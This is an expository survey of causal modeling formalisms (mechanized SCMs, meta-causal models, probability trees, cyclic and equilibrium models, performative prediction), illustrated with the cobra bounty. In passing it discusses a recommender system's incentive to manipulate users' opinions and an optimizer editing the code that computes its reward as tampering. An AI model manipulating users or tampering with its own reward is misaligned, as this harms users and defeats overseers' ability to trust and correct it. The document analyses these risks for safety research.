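These cases assume that either everybody knows about an intervention in time or nobody does. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* drops this assumption and lets each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. When the bounty ended, the farms held 5,000 unsold snakes because the farmers hadn't known the authorities were about to stop paying. With enough warning, they could have stopped breeding and delivered their remaining stock, and the wild population would have stayed at 8,500.

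### Two systems with the same ordinary graph

Mechanism variables can also show differences that an ordinary graph leaves out. For example, Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender system for predicted clicks. On their graph, this removed the incentive to manipulate users' opinions.

Kenton and colleagues show that the conclusion depends on how developers obtain the predictions. Suppose the developers train the predictor on data about past users. If people began to respond differently to recommended posts, the data would change, which would change the predictor and then the recommender's policy. The mechanized graph therefore has a path from the way posts affect opinions to the system's decision rule. Kenton and colleagues take this to mean that the system influences its users in a goal-directed way. If the developers instead derive the predictions by a procedure that doesn't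 depend on how posts affect people, the path disappears, although the ordinary graph stays the same.

They conclude that incentive analysis on an ordinary graph is reliable only if no arrows lead into the mechanisms of non-decision variables. This is a serious objection to the view that a larger fixed graph is enough, at least as people apply that view in practice. A defender could add the training data and the predictor's parameters as ordinary variables, but would first have to notice that they matter.

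The mechanized graph also helps analysts decide how to draw an agent, a question Carey's Q-learner example left open. Kenton and colleagues consider a program with two parts: a critic that estimates the reward for each action, and an actor that uses those estimates to choose actions. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude from the graph that the program isn't trying to influence its environment. An experiment can expose this mistake by changing how the environment responds to actions. The critic then changes its estimates and the actor changes its behavior in turn, so both belong on the graph as agents.

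In principle, an analyst could find every arrow by holding all but two variables fixed, changing one of the two and watching the other. The analyst must be able to set each variable and each mechanism, and the agents must find out about the changes. Even then, the result depends on which variables the analyst includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. If all three are on the graph, the method identifies the blueprint as the decision, but if the analyst omits the blueprint, it identifies the thermometer instead.

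### Machines that move between causal graphs

Willig and colleagues treat the whole pattern of causal relations as a state of the system and model how the system moves from one state to another, rather than giving each mechanism its own node.

In a meta-causal model, each arrow has a type, such as "raises" or "lowers", with a special type for "no arrow". For N variables, the types form an N × N matrix called the meta-causal state. The entry in row i and column j is the type of effect that variable i has on variable j. The model is a finite-state machine. It has a set of possible meta-causal states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the condition of the environment.

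When agent A follows agent B, the matrix has an arrow from B's position to A's. If A decides to stand still, this entry changes to "no arrow". In an ordinary analysis, B's position would be the cause of A's position. Willig and colleagues argue that A's policy is the root cause at the higher level, because the arrow wouldn't exist without it, though they accept both answers as valid.

In a game of tag, each player's position always affects the other's, so the arrows stay the same. Each arrow's type is either "chasing" or "escaping", and the types swap when one player tags the other. An observer can tell the types apart by multiplying one player's velocity by the other's relative position. If A is at 0 and B is at 5 on a line, and A moves right at a speed of 1, the product is 5, which is positive, so A is chasing. If A moves left at the same speed, the product is −5, so A is escaping.

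Willig and colleagues prove that a meta-causal model reduces to an ordinary SCM with one extra variable if the system never leaves the state it starts in. A fixed graph with that variable can therefore represent systems that differ from place to place or from one run to the next. The theorem doesn't cover systems whose own behavior moves them from one state to another.

Their example of such a system is a model of stress on a scale from 0 to 1. Stress fades if it starts below a threshold slightly above 0.5, and sustains itself if it starts higher. With no outside pressure, a person's stress falls from 0.4 to 0.14 in one step. An outside pressure of 0.6 during that step instead raises it to 0.93, and it stays high after the pressure ends. A fixed graph with time steps can reproduce all of this, but knowing whether the stress is sustaining itself is still useful for treatment. A drug that lowers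 the person's stress once, from 0.93 to 0.7, leaves it above the threshold, so it climbs back to 0.93.

Types also discard information, and Willig and colleagues acknowledge that in general one can't recover the equations from them. In the bounty example, the equation for wild cobras changed from 10,000 − deliveries to 15,000 − deliveries once the farms were full. Both equations have the type "lowers", so a model with only these types would miss a change that makes the officials' prediction wrong by 5,000 snakes. A modeler could define finer types, but would need to know which differences matter.

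Learning the states from data is difficult even for two variables. Willig and colleagues generated data from between one and four linear mechanisms and tested whether an algorithm could recover the number, with 100 datasets for each. When all the mechanisms were equally common, the results were:

| True number of mechanisms | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 17 | 2 |
| 2 | 54 | 5 | 41 |
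| 3 | 22 | 10 | 68 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 92 |

The algorithm was at least cautious, mostly giving no answer when the problem became hard. Larger systems have many more possible states. Ten variables and three types of arrow allow 3^100 matrices, or about 5 × 10^47, although a real system would visit only a few of them.

### Trees in which causal order can vary

In an ordinary causal graph without loops, each arrow has one direction. In a probability tree, the direction of causation can differ between branches. The tree's nodes are possible states of a process, its branches have probabilities, and each path from the root to an endpoint is a complete history. *Algorithms for Causal Reasoning in Probability Trees* (Genewein, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which Y affects Z when X is 0, but Z affects Y when X is 1.

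If officials set a cobra bounty in advance, the bounty affects the number of wild cobras. If they first count the cobras and then decide what to pay, the number of cobras affects the bounty. A tree can start with the choice between these procedures, with each branch having its own causal order.

A tree can also represent uncertainty about the causal order. In *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, Ortega and Braun (2013) describe a device with a green light and a red light. Either green affects red or red affects green, and the two possibilities are equally likely at first. The light that comes first in the causal order is on with probability 1/2, and the other matches it with probability 3/4.

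If we merely see that both lights are on, we learn nothing about the order, because this is equally likely either way. Now suppose we switch the green light on ourselves and the red light comes on. The probability of this is 3/4 if green affects red, but only 1/2 if red affects green, since in that case our switch has no effect on the red light. The probability that green affects red rises to

(1/2 × 3/4) / (1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/5

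Ortega and Braun point out that a single graphical model can't represent this inference, because the unknown quantity determines which way the arrow points.

Trees also allow a kind of intervention that is useful for thinking about optimizers. The modeler names an event, such as "the authorities pay out more than 10,000", and an algorithm by Genewein and colleagues finds every point in the tree where the next step could rule the event out. Changing the probabilities at those points makes the event certain. The change might involve hunting in one branch and farming in another. An official could use this to search for routes to a large payout, but only among histories already in the tree, because these interventions change a tree's probabilities and not its structure.

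The main disadvantage of trees is their size. A causal graph is more compact whenever both can represent the same system, because a tree doesn't show which variables are independent. *CP-logic* (2009) adds that a tree puts all its events in a single order even when the order doesn't matter. If Mary and John may each throw a rock at a window, a tree has to specify who decides first, though the causal laws require only that Mary decides to throw before her rock hits. Trees also lack an equivalent of Pearl's rules for working out when the effect of an intervention can be estimated from observations alone.

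### How the formalisms handle the four structural changes

All these formalisms can represent at least some altered mechanisms, but they differ on the other changes:

| Formalism | New variable | New arrow between ordinary variables | Altered mechanism | New feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanized SCM | No | Only if already drawn but inactive | Yes | Only between mechanism variables |
| Causal game with added variables | Yes, once someone names it | Yes, once someone names it | Yes | Only between mechanism variables |
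| Meta-causal model | No | Yes | Only if the type changes | Yes |
| Probability tree | No | Yes, in a separate branch | Yes, in a separate branch | Only as a sequence of steps |

New variables are the hardest case. A meta-causal model has a fixed number of variables, because its states are all matrices of the same size. The officials would have to include farmed snakes from the start and fill that row and column with "no arrow". In a probability tree, every variable must have a value in every history, so the number of farmed snakes would be 0 in histories without farms. A branch with farms could have probability 0 until farming became possible, which is much the same as adding a switch to a fixed graph.

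*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* takes this view furthest. It proves that every intervention on a causal game, as the paper defines interventions, combines four basic operations: fixing a variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. After adding a variable, the modeler must work out again which mechanisms affect each agent's choice of decision rule. The modeler also still has to think of the farms before adding a variable for them. Only models that generate variables by a rule avoid the need to list them.

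### Actions that change mechanisms

The definition of a mechanized SCM also excludes arrows from ordinary variables to mechanism variables, a gap that is important for strong optimizers. A mechanism variable can have arrows only to its ordinary variable and to other mechanism variables. If experiments reveal an arrow from an ordinary variable to a mechanism variable, the discovery procedure of Kenton and colleagues returns an error. The causal games of Hammond and colleagues are stricter, because arrows between mechanisms can lead only to decision rules. Nothing in such a game can therefore change the payment rule, although an agent can adapt to it.

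An optimizer can change a mechanism through an ordinary action. If a farmer bribes a clerk to count every snake twice, the bribe changes the mechanism for recorded deliveries. A program does the same when it edits the code that computes its reward.

A graph can include the missing arrows if it has a separate copy of each variable for each moment. Kenton and colleagues demonstrate this with a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives a reward. Its choice and reward in the first round affect its decision rule in the second, so arrows lead from the first round's ordinary variables to the second round's mechanism variable. They then remove the first round's choice and reward and merge the copies of each mechanism. This leaves an arrow from the mechanism for rewards to the decision rule, as in the mouse example. The compact graph summarizes a longer one in which actions affect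 mechanisms. A longer graph can also represent the bribe, as an action in one month that affects how the clerk counts in the next.

This answers the objection that such models can't represent tampering, but the modeler has to decide which arrows to include from one month's variables to the next month's mechanisms. With ten ordinary variables, there are 100 possible arrows. The compact graph is meant for situations that repeat until learning has settled down. A program may need to edit its reward code only once, so anyone worried about such an edit has to keep the longer graph.

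Agents may also gain by influencing one another's decision rules, a possibility Kenton and colleagues exclude by assumption. In one of their examples, A's choice affects only B's utility, and B's choice affects A's. A could still benefit from having a decision rule that B knows about and adapts to. Kenton and colleagues' procedure fails to identify A's choice as a decision in this example. They leave open which agents learn to influence others' decision rules.

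## Cyclic models and the view that feedback loops belong in the graph

Most causal graphs are acyclic, which means that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. This makes them easy to calculate with. An analyst starts with the variables that have no direct causes on the graph, then calculates each of the others once all its direct causes have values. For any given noise values, this yields exactly one value for every variable.

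Many systems have no such order. The price of a product affects how much of it people buy, which in turn affects the price. Officials create the same kind of loop when they raise the snake bounty whenever people turn in many snakes. A modeler can remove the loop by giving each variable a separate copy for each moment, but often the available data show only where the system settled. Some researchers therefore keep the loop in the graph and solve its equations together. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) examines which advantages of acyclic SCMs remain when loops are allowed, and under what conditions.

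### The bounty loop

Suppose villagers kill 1,000 cobras a year near their homes whatever the bounty, and hunt another 500 for each unit of bounty. Officials take large deliveries as a sign that cobras are numerous, so they pay 1 per snake plus another 1 for every 1,000 deliveries:

- deliveries = 1,000 + 500 × bounty
- bounty = 1 + deliveries / 1,000

We can't compute either value before the other, but we can substitute the second equation into the first. This gives deliveries = 1,500 + 0.5 × deliveries, so there are 3,000 deliveries and the bounty is 4.

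Now farmers start supplying another 500 snakes per unit of bounty. The first equation becomes deliveries = 1,000 + 1,000 × bounty, and substitution gives deliveries = 2,000 + deliveries, which no number satisfies. The graph still has the same two variables and two arrows, and each equation makes sense by itself. In reality, deliveries and the bounty would presumably climb until something outside the model stopped them, such as an empty treasury.

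The problem comes from the product of the effects around the loop, which is at first 500 × 1/1,000 = 0.5 and which the farms raise to 1. A linear loop of two variables has exactly one solution unless this product equals 1. In the supplement to their paper, Bongers and colleagues give the corresponding test for linear models of any size: the matrix I − B must be invertible, where I is the identity matrix and B holds the coefficients of the variables' effects on one another.

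| Extra deliveries per unit of bounty | Product around the loop | Deliveries | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 3,000 | 4 |
| 900 | 0.9 | 19,000 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1 | No solution | No solution |
| 1,500 | 1.5 | −5,000 | −4 |

The last row shows that passing the test isn't enough. The equations have exactly one solution, but nobody can deliver −5,000 snakes.

A defender of cyclic models can answer that the equations were too simple. If the treasury never pays more than 10 per snake, the loop with the farms has a solution again, at a bounty of 10 and 11,000 deliveries. This is a good reply, but it depends on the modeler knowing the limit, which they couldn't have learned from figures recorded while the bounty was 4.

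### Simple models

A model can also lose its solution when somebody intervenes on it. Suppose the officials respond to the farms with inspections. They carry out one inspection per unit of bounty, and each inspection keeps 500 farmed snakes from being delivered:

- inspections = bounty
- deliveries = 1,000 + 1,000 × bounty − 500 × inspections
- bounty = 1 + deliveries / 1,000

The solution is again 3,000 deliveries and a bounty of 4, with 4 inspections. Then the farmers bribe the inspectors to stay home. The bribe is an ordinary hard intervention that sets inspections to 0, but the other two equations now have no solution.

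Bongers and colleagues avoid such cases by requiring a unique solution for each part of the model as well as for the whole. They call an SCM simple if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for the variables that those equations set, whatever values the other variables take. They allow exceptions for noise values with probability zero. Every acyclic SCM is simple, and so is the original bounty loop. The model with inspections isn't, because its equations for deliveries and the bounty have no solution when inspections stay at 0.

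This condition restores three useful properties that models with loops can lack. One is that each hard intervention has a definite result, because the model remains simple after the intervention.

Loops can also prevent an analyst from leaving variables out. In an acyclic model, the analyst can remove a variable by substituting its equation into the others. This fails in an example from Bongers and colleagues, where a variable A has the equation A = A + B + C. The equation holds only if B + C = 0, so the model has no solution when somebody sets B and C to 1. No model of B and C alone can reproduce this, because setting both leaves no equation to solve. In a simple model, the analyst can remove any set of variables without changing the predictions about the rest.

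Simplicity also ensures that one variable can affect another only if a path of arrows leads from the first to the second. Bongers and colleagues give essentially this example of a model without that guarantee. A variable B equals 1 if A = C, and otherwise has to equal B + 1, which is impossible. C can take any value, and D copies C. The only solutions have C equal to A, so setting A to 5 makes D equal 5, although no path leads from A to D. The incentive criterion for CIDs relies on missing paths, so applying it to a graph like this could wrongly rule out an incentive.

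### Reading independence off a graph with loops

Analysts also use causal graphs to work out which variables are independent. For acyclic graphs they use a rule called d-separation. Two variables are independent, given a set of known variables, if every path between them contains a variable that blocks it. A path may run along or against the arrows. A collider, which is a variable where two arrows on the path meet head to head, blocks the path unless it or a variable downstream of it is known. Any other variable on the path blocks it only if that variable is known.

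This rule can fail when the graph has a loop. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, X1 and X2 are independent noise, and two other variables affect each other:

- X3 = X1 × X4 + noise
- X4 = X2 × X3 + noise

Suppose we know X3 and X4. The path X1 → X3 → X4 ← X2 is blocked at X3, which is known and isn't a collider on that path. The other path, X1 → X3 ← X4 ← X2, is blocked at X4 for the same reason. By d-separation, X1 and X2 should therefore be independent given X3 and X4, but they aren't.

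This happens because the loop multiplies the noise by 1/(1 − X1X2), which puts the factor |1 − X1X2| in the formula for the probability of the observed X3 and X4. No other factor involves both X1 and X2, so once we have observed X3 and X4, learning X1 gives us information about X2.

Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij developed the replacement rule, sigma-separation. It works like d-separation, except that a known variable that isn't a collider blocks a path only if one of its arrows on that path leads out of its own loop. X3's arrow on the first path leads to X4, which is in the same loop, so X3 doesn't block that path. X4 doesn't block the other path for the same reason. The rule therefore doesn't predict that X1 and X2 are independent. In an acyclic graph, no arrow leads to a variable in the same loop, so the two rules agree.

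To justify the rule, we can replace the loop with its solution. X3 and X4 then each depend directly on X1, X2 and both noise terms, and the arrows between X3 and X4 disappear. This graph is acyclic, so d-separation works on it and gives the same answers as sigma-separation on the original graph. The acyclic version matches the original only for observations. Setting X3 to 1 changes X4 in the original model but not in the acyclic one.

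Sigma-separation is safer than d-separation because it implies fewer independences, but it is also less informative. In many linear models and some models with discrete variables, the independences implied by d-separation still hold despite the loop, and an analyst who used only sigma-separation would miss some of them.

### How an optimizer can leave the safe class

Bongers and colleagues describe the example with X1 and X2 as simple, but it doesn't quite meet their own definition. If someone sets X1 and X2 both to 1, the equations have a solution only if the two noise terms sum to exactly 0, which has probability zero. This hardly matters for observations, because random noise will almost never make X1X2 equal exactly 1, but it matters for interventions because a person can easily choose two values whose product is 1.

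An optimizer can't destroy the solution of a simple model by setting variables to constants. The farmers instead changed the mechanism for deliveries from 500 snakes per unit of bounty to 1,000, which turned a simple model into one with no solution. Bongers and colleagues acknowledge that mechanism changes are at least as relevant as hard interventions, but leave them out of their theory. Their guarantees therefore cover an optimizer that sets variables to constants in a cyclic system, but not one that strengthens the feedback.

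### Two depositors

The equations in a loop can also have more than one solution. Suppose two people have money in a bank that can't pay both of them at once, and each withdraws if and only if the other does. Each equation sets one depositor's choice equal to the other's, so there are two solutions, one in which both withdraw and one in which both leave their money in the bank. Neither the equations nor the graph, which has one arrow in each direction, determines which outcome occurs, because that depends on how the depositors started.

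Ferradini, Gitton and Vilasini (2025), in *Cyclic functional causal models beyond unique solvability with a graph separation theorem*, propose a rule that assigns definite probabilities in such cases. For the depositors, the rule cuts the loop by replacing the second depositor's influence on the first with a random guess, computes what both depositors do, and keeps only the cases in which the guess was right. Either guess turns out to be right here, so a run on the bank has probability 1/2. The rule works for any model whose variables have finitely many values, except models that never have a solution. It has its own test for independence, p-separation, which is valid for all these models.

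The rule is consistent, but there is little reason to treat its probabilities as forecasts. If every pair of nervous depositors had an even chance of causing a run, few banks would survive. A similar problem arises when a loop has solutions only for some values of its causes. In another example from Ferradini and colleagues, two independent coins affect a loop that has two solutions when the coins match and none when they differ. The rule discards the cases without a solution, which makes the coins perfectly correlated. Real coins would still differ half the time, and the equations don't describe what would happen then.

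When a cyclic model has multiple solutions, an optimizer can easily change the outcome. Someone who has bet against the bank can send one depositor a false report that the other has withdrawn. Once both have taken their money out, each has a reason to stay out, even if they later learn that the report was false. The graph and both equations are the same after the run as before it.

### Predictions that change what they predict

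Machine learning has a feedback loop when a prediction influences the outcome it predicts. If a navigation app recommends the fastest road and every driver takes it, the road fills up and the recommendation becomes wrong. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave this problem a general mathematical form in *Performative Prediction*, where they call a prediction performative if it influences its target.

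In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a public forecast can be correct even though people react to it. According to *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), this requires only that the outcome depend continuously on the forecast. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1. At a forecast of 0 the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be higher. If the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast rises, the two must be equal at some forecast.

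The bounty loop with farms is continuous, but nothing limits deliveries, so the argument doesn't apply until the treasury sets a maximum bounty. The argument also shows only that a correct forecast exists, not that anyone will find it.

Developers usually respond to performative effects by retraining. They deploy a model, collect data on how people behave under it, fit a new model to those data and deploy that. Perdomo and colleagues ask when this process settles down. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of the data when people respond to model θ. The answer depends on three numbers:

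- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data shift when the deployed model changes. If two models differ by Δ, their data distributions differ by at most εΔ.
- β limits how much the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, changes when the data change by one unit.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss as a function of θ. A large γ means that the loss has a sharp minimum.

Suppose two deployed models differ by Δ, and we retrain each on the data it produces. The datasets differ by at most εΔ, so at any given θ the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most βεΔ. Because each slope rises by at least γ per unit of θ, the points where the slopes reach zero are at most βεΔ/γ apart. These points are the two retrained models. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between models by at most

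εβ/γ

If this number is below 1, the gap shrinks every time, and retraining converges to the same model wherever it starts. That model is performatively stable, which means it is the best fit to the data it produces.

The bounty loop is a special case. Suppose the officials forecast θ deliveries and set the bounty at 1 + θ/1,000, and hunters deliver 1,500 + 0.5θ snakes on average. If the officials minimize half the squared error, β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so retraining converges to the stable forecast of 3,000. With the farms, deliveries are 2,000 + θ, so ε is 1 and deliveries exceed any forecast by 2,000.

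This approach has an important advantage over drawing a graph because it doesn't require anyone to list the ways people might respond. The theorem uses ε to cover all of them together, so it would still hold if people unexpectedly farmed snakes on a small scale. But somebody has to know that ε will stay small enough, and officials who estimated ε before the farming began would have got 0.5.

The condition on γ is also hard to meet. *Performative Prediction* proves that retraining can fail to converge when the loss lacks this minimum curvature, even if the sensitivity is arbitrarily small, and the losses of most neural networks lack it. But developers don't need to find the exact best fit in each round, since retraining with one gradient step per round also converges if the sensitivity is small enough.

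*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the condition on sensitivity for data that respond only partly to the model. If α is the share of the data that doesn't respond, the factor becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ. In the farm example, the officials' factor was 1. If half their data came from a source unaffected by the forecast, the factor would be 0.5 and retraining would converge.

### Stable models and optimal models

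A stable model can still be a bad one. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines *performative risk* as a model's average loss on the data that the model itself produces. An optimal model minimizes this risk. Retraining doesn't directly minimize it, because each round treats the latest data as fixed and ignores how the next model will affect people.

For example, suppose a shopkeeper chooses an amount of advertising θ between 0 and 1. Advertising costs θ²/2 and brings in zθ, where z is the public's interest in the shop. For a given z, the best choice is θ = z. But interest depends on advertising, and settles at z = 0.75θ. Each time the shopkeeper adjusts advertising to match interest, interest falls to three quarters of the new amount, so advertising shrinks toward 0, where the profit is 0. A shopkeeper who kept θ at 1 would earn 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

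If we treat negative profit as the loss, β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies and retraining reliably leads to the stable point, which here is the worst choice available. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that a problem's only stable point can maximize the performative risk, and that the gap between it and the optimum can be arbitrarily large. It also cites a result by Perdomo and colleagues that stable and optimal points lie at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. The two are therefore close when a model has little influence on people, but can be far apart when its influence is strong.

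### Causal versions of the problem

Even an optimal predictor may do nothing to advance an institution's goal, since accuracy is only one thing the institution might want. Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, study institutions that want their scores to be accurate and also to give people a reason to improve. They model people's responses on a causal graph, where each person spends a limited budget on soft interventions that raise their score.

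In their simplest graph, X1 → Y → X2, people can work on X1, which affects the goal Y, which in turn affects the proxy X2. For example, mathematics courses might raise a student's research ability, which leads to better recommendation letters. Suppose each unit of X1 adds 1 to Y, each unit of Y adds 2 to X2, and the institution rewards X2. Suppose also that changing X1 by a and X2 directly by b takes a² + b² units of effort. A student with 5 units of effort does best with a = 2 and b = 1. The score rises by 5, with 4 from real improvement and 1 from flattering the letter writers. A proxy downstream of the goal can therefore be a useful incentive, provided that faking it isn't much easier than earning it.

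The institution learns the directions of the arrows by trying one scoring rule after another and observing how people respond. Yan and colleagues show that this takes n rounds for n variables under some kinds of costs, and at most n(n − 1)/2 rounds under a broader class. This is a promising use of feedback, because people's attempts to raise their scores reveal the graph. But the method assumes that the graph is acyclic, that its variables have no hidden common causes, and that the institution already knows which pairs of variables have an arrow between them. It would not discover variables missing from the list, such as the snake farms.

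Another causal approach is to make the forecast conditional. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) studies such forecasts in models that can be read as SCMs. In the bounty example, officials could publish a forecast for each possible bounty instead of a single number. A forecast of 3,000 deliveries at a bounty of 4 stays correct whatever bounty they choose, as long as the forecast affects deliveries only through the bounty. The farms would still make it wrong by raising deliveries at that bounty to 5,000.

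*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that performativity is the basic condition of all applied machine learning, and that institutions should respond with continuous engagement instead of searching for an equilibrium. This contrast is too sharp when ε is small, because regular retraining is a form of continuous engagement and works well. The criticism is stronger for the bounty with farms, where retraining can never close the gap of 2,000 snakes and the officials would have to change how they set the bounty.

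## Equilibrium models and the view that restoring time removes the loops

Once farms had raised the product around the bounty loop to 1, the officials' equations had no solution, but villagers would still have delivered some number of snakes each year. A cyclic model describes only the state a system settles into. Some researchers conclude that a loop is a sign that the modeler has left out time and should put it back.

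### Setting rates of change to zero

A differential equation gives a variable's rate of change at each moment. Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, uses a simple one for the pressure P of a gas with volume V, temperature T and amount n, where R is a constant of nature:

rate of change of P = α(nRT/V − P)

The pressure rises when it is below nRT/V and falls when it is above. Setting its rate of change to zero gives an equilibrium model, P = nRT/V, which is a form of the ideal gas law.

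The equilibrium model no longer contains the constant α, so it is the same however fast the pressure adjusts. If α is 0.1 per second, the pressure closes half of any gap in 7 seconds, and if α is 0.001, it takes about 12 minutes. A negative α would also give the same model, although the pressure would then move away from equilibrium.

Sometimes people need the lost information. Beretta imagines a government that fixes the number of births per year indefinitely. If nothing else changes, the age structure settles after about 110 years, roughly the longest human lifespan. A pensions minister would care more about the age structure in the decades before it settles.

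### An enzyme reaction that no SCM fully represents

Setting rates to zero also discards information about where the system started. This is harmless if the system settles in the same state wherever it starts. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) uses a basic biochemical reaction to show what goes wrong when the final state depends on the starting point.

An enzyme E binds a substrate S to form a complex C. The complex either falls apart again or releases the enzyme and a product P. Substrate flows in at a constant rate k0, and product drains away. If the letters also stand for concentrations, the rates of change are:

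- S: k0 − k1·S·E + k-1·C
- E: −k1·S·E + (k-1 + k2)·C
- C: k1·S·E − (k-1 + k2)·C
- P: k2·C − k3·P

Setting each rate to zero and solving for the variable in question gives an SCM:

- S = (k0 + k-1·C) / (k1·E)
- E = (k-1 + k2)·C / (k1·S)
- C = k1·S·E / (k-1 + k2)
- P = k2·C / k3

The equations for E and C are the same equation rearranged, so the model has only three independent equations for four unknowns and therefore infinitely many solutions. The real reaction settles at just one of them because the total amount of enzyme, E + C, stays at its starting value.

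Blom and colleagues simulate the reaction with k0 = 0.4, k-1 = 0.3, k1 = 1.0 and k2 = 1.1. The complex then settles at k0/k2, or about 0.36. The other values depend on how much enzyme there was at the start:

| Total enzyme | Complex C | Free enzyme E | Substrate S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 0.31 |

Both rows satisfy the same structural equations, which give no way to choose between them.

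Blom and colleagues prove that no other SCM on these four concentrations does better. Suppose an experimenter holds E, C and P constant. S then settles where its rate of change is zero, so an SCM that predicts every such experiment correctly must contain the equation for S given above. The same argument applies to the other three variables. A correct SCM must therefore consist of these four equations, and none of them includes the total amount of enzyme.

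A defender of larger graphs might add a node for the starting total. This doesn't help by itself, because an experimenter who holds the other three concentrations constant always finds the same E, whatever the total was at the start. (Holding a concentration constant means adding or removing molecules as needed, so the total is no longer conserved.)

Blom and colleagues also show that an SCM on S, E and P completely describes the equilibrium, including its dependence on the starting total, as long as nobody intervenes on C. Despite the theorem, a modeler who is sure that nobody can intervene on the complex can use that SCM safely.

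### Constraints that switch off

Blom and colleagues propose causal constraints models as a more general alternative to SCMs. Such a model consists of equations, each with a list of the interventions under which it still holds. This list can contain any interventions, whereas an equation in an SCM belongs to one variable and fails only when somebody sets that variable. For example, "supply equals demand" holds unless somebody fixes the price.

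For the enzyme, the four rate equations each hold unless somebody sets the variable in question. Two further constraints supply the missing information:

- E + C equals its starting value, unless somebody sets E or C.
- S − E equals its starting value if somebody sets C but not S or E.

These six constraints give the right equilibrium under every hard intervention and have no solution when the reaction never settles. For instance, holding the complex at 0.3 makes S − E rise by 0.4 − 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.07 per unit of time forever.

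Blom and colleagues prove that a causal constraints model exists for every system of differential equations whose solution is unique under each intervention. Their proof writes a separate constraint for each set of variables that could be held fixed, which means 1,024 constraints for ten variables. They also give a compact method that adds conservation laws to the rate equations, as in the enzyme example. This method works if the constraints never allow more than one solution and the system settles whenever it has a resting point.

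Another advantage of causal constraints models is that they can mark the gas law as holding under all interventions. With the volume and amount of gas constant, an SCM needs two copies of the law, one that sets pressure and one that sets temperature. If an intervention sets both variables, the SCM allows values that violate the law, whereas the causal constraints model has no solution for those values.

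The main drawback of these models is that Blom and colleagues left graphs to future work, so an analyst can't look for a path from a decision to utility, as with a CID. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) takes a different approach that builds on chain graphs, which collect variables into groups. Arrows lead from one group to another, and the variables within a group settle together, given the values of the group's causes. An analyst can then read the direction of cause and effect between groups, but not within them.

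Causal constraints also depend on a list that somebody writes beforehand. The officials' equation, wild cobras = 10,000 − deliveries, is in effect a conservation law, since every cobra is either still in the wild or has been delivered. The officials could have noted that it fails if somebody sets either number directly. But farmers bred new cobras instead, which the list leaves out because it covers only interventions on variables in the model.

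### A piston that someone pins

An equilibrium model can also wrongly predict the effect of an intervention, even when it describes the undisturbed system perfectly. Yumi Iwasaki and Herbert Simon showed in 1994 that the causal relations in a system can change as it settles. In *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, Dash (2003) proved that letting a system settle and then intervening on the resulting model can lead to a different model than intervening first and letting the system settle afterward.

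In *Intervening and Letting Go*, Weinberger considers a gas in a heat bath under a movable piston. The weight on the piston determines the pressure, the bath determines the temperature, and the volume adjusts. The equilibrium graph has arrows from pressure and temperature to volume.

In convenient units, the volume of the gas is V = T/P, which is 3 at a temperature of 300 and a pressure of 100. Suppose we then pin the piston in place and heat the bath to 400. On the equilibrium graph, the pin only removes the arrows into volume, so the predicted pressure is still 100. In reality, the pressure of the trapped gas rises to 400/3, or about 133. Pinning the piston creates arrows from volume and temperature to pressure that the equilibrium graph lacks.

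The differential equations give the right answer because they include the feedback that brings the piston to rest. The volume affects the pressure, the pressure affects the force on the piston, and the force affects the piston's motion, which changes the volume. Pinning the piston breaks this loop. According to Weinberger, the causal order changes whenever a variable regulates itself through other variables in this way. The bounty loop is less prone to this problem because each of its equations describes how one variable responds to the other. If the officials hold the bounty at 2, hunters deliver 2,000 snakes, whichever causal order we use.

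Dash found a worse case in the same apparatus. If somebody fixes the force on the underside of the piston, nothing can bring the forces back into balance, so there is no equilibrium. He also simulated a filling bathtub, which has four equilibrium graphs, each correct at a different time scale. As he varied the interval between measurements, a learning program recovered all four in turn.

Dash took such results as an objection to causal reasoning with equilibrium models. Weinberger replies that the model of the movable piston is no worse than the model of the pinned one, because the first can't predict the effect of inserting the pin and the second can't predict the effect of removing it. Standard causal modeling has an operation for holding a variable fixed but none for releasing it, so only the first failure looks like a false prediction.

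This is a fair defense of each model in its own setting, but it doesn't help someone who has to predict the behavior of an optimizer with access to the pin. That person needs both models and a way to know which applies, and the differential equations provide all three. The point also applies to thermostats and living bodies. *Homeostasis and Causal Control* (Weinberger, 2025) argues that, contrary to a common description, feedback control doesn't keep the controlled variable constant, and that intervening on the variable disrupts the mechanism. A thermostat, for example, works only if the temperature is free to drift.

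### Kalinin's case for putting time back

Kalinin argues that no loop exists at any single moment in a large class of physical systems, those in which every influence takes time to travel and no equation has to hold instantaneously. If X affects Y and Y affects X, then X now affects Y a little later, which affects X later still. With a separate copy of each variable for each moment, every arrow points forward in time, so the graph can't contain a loop. Kalinin calls the apparent loop an artifact of suppressing time.

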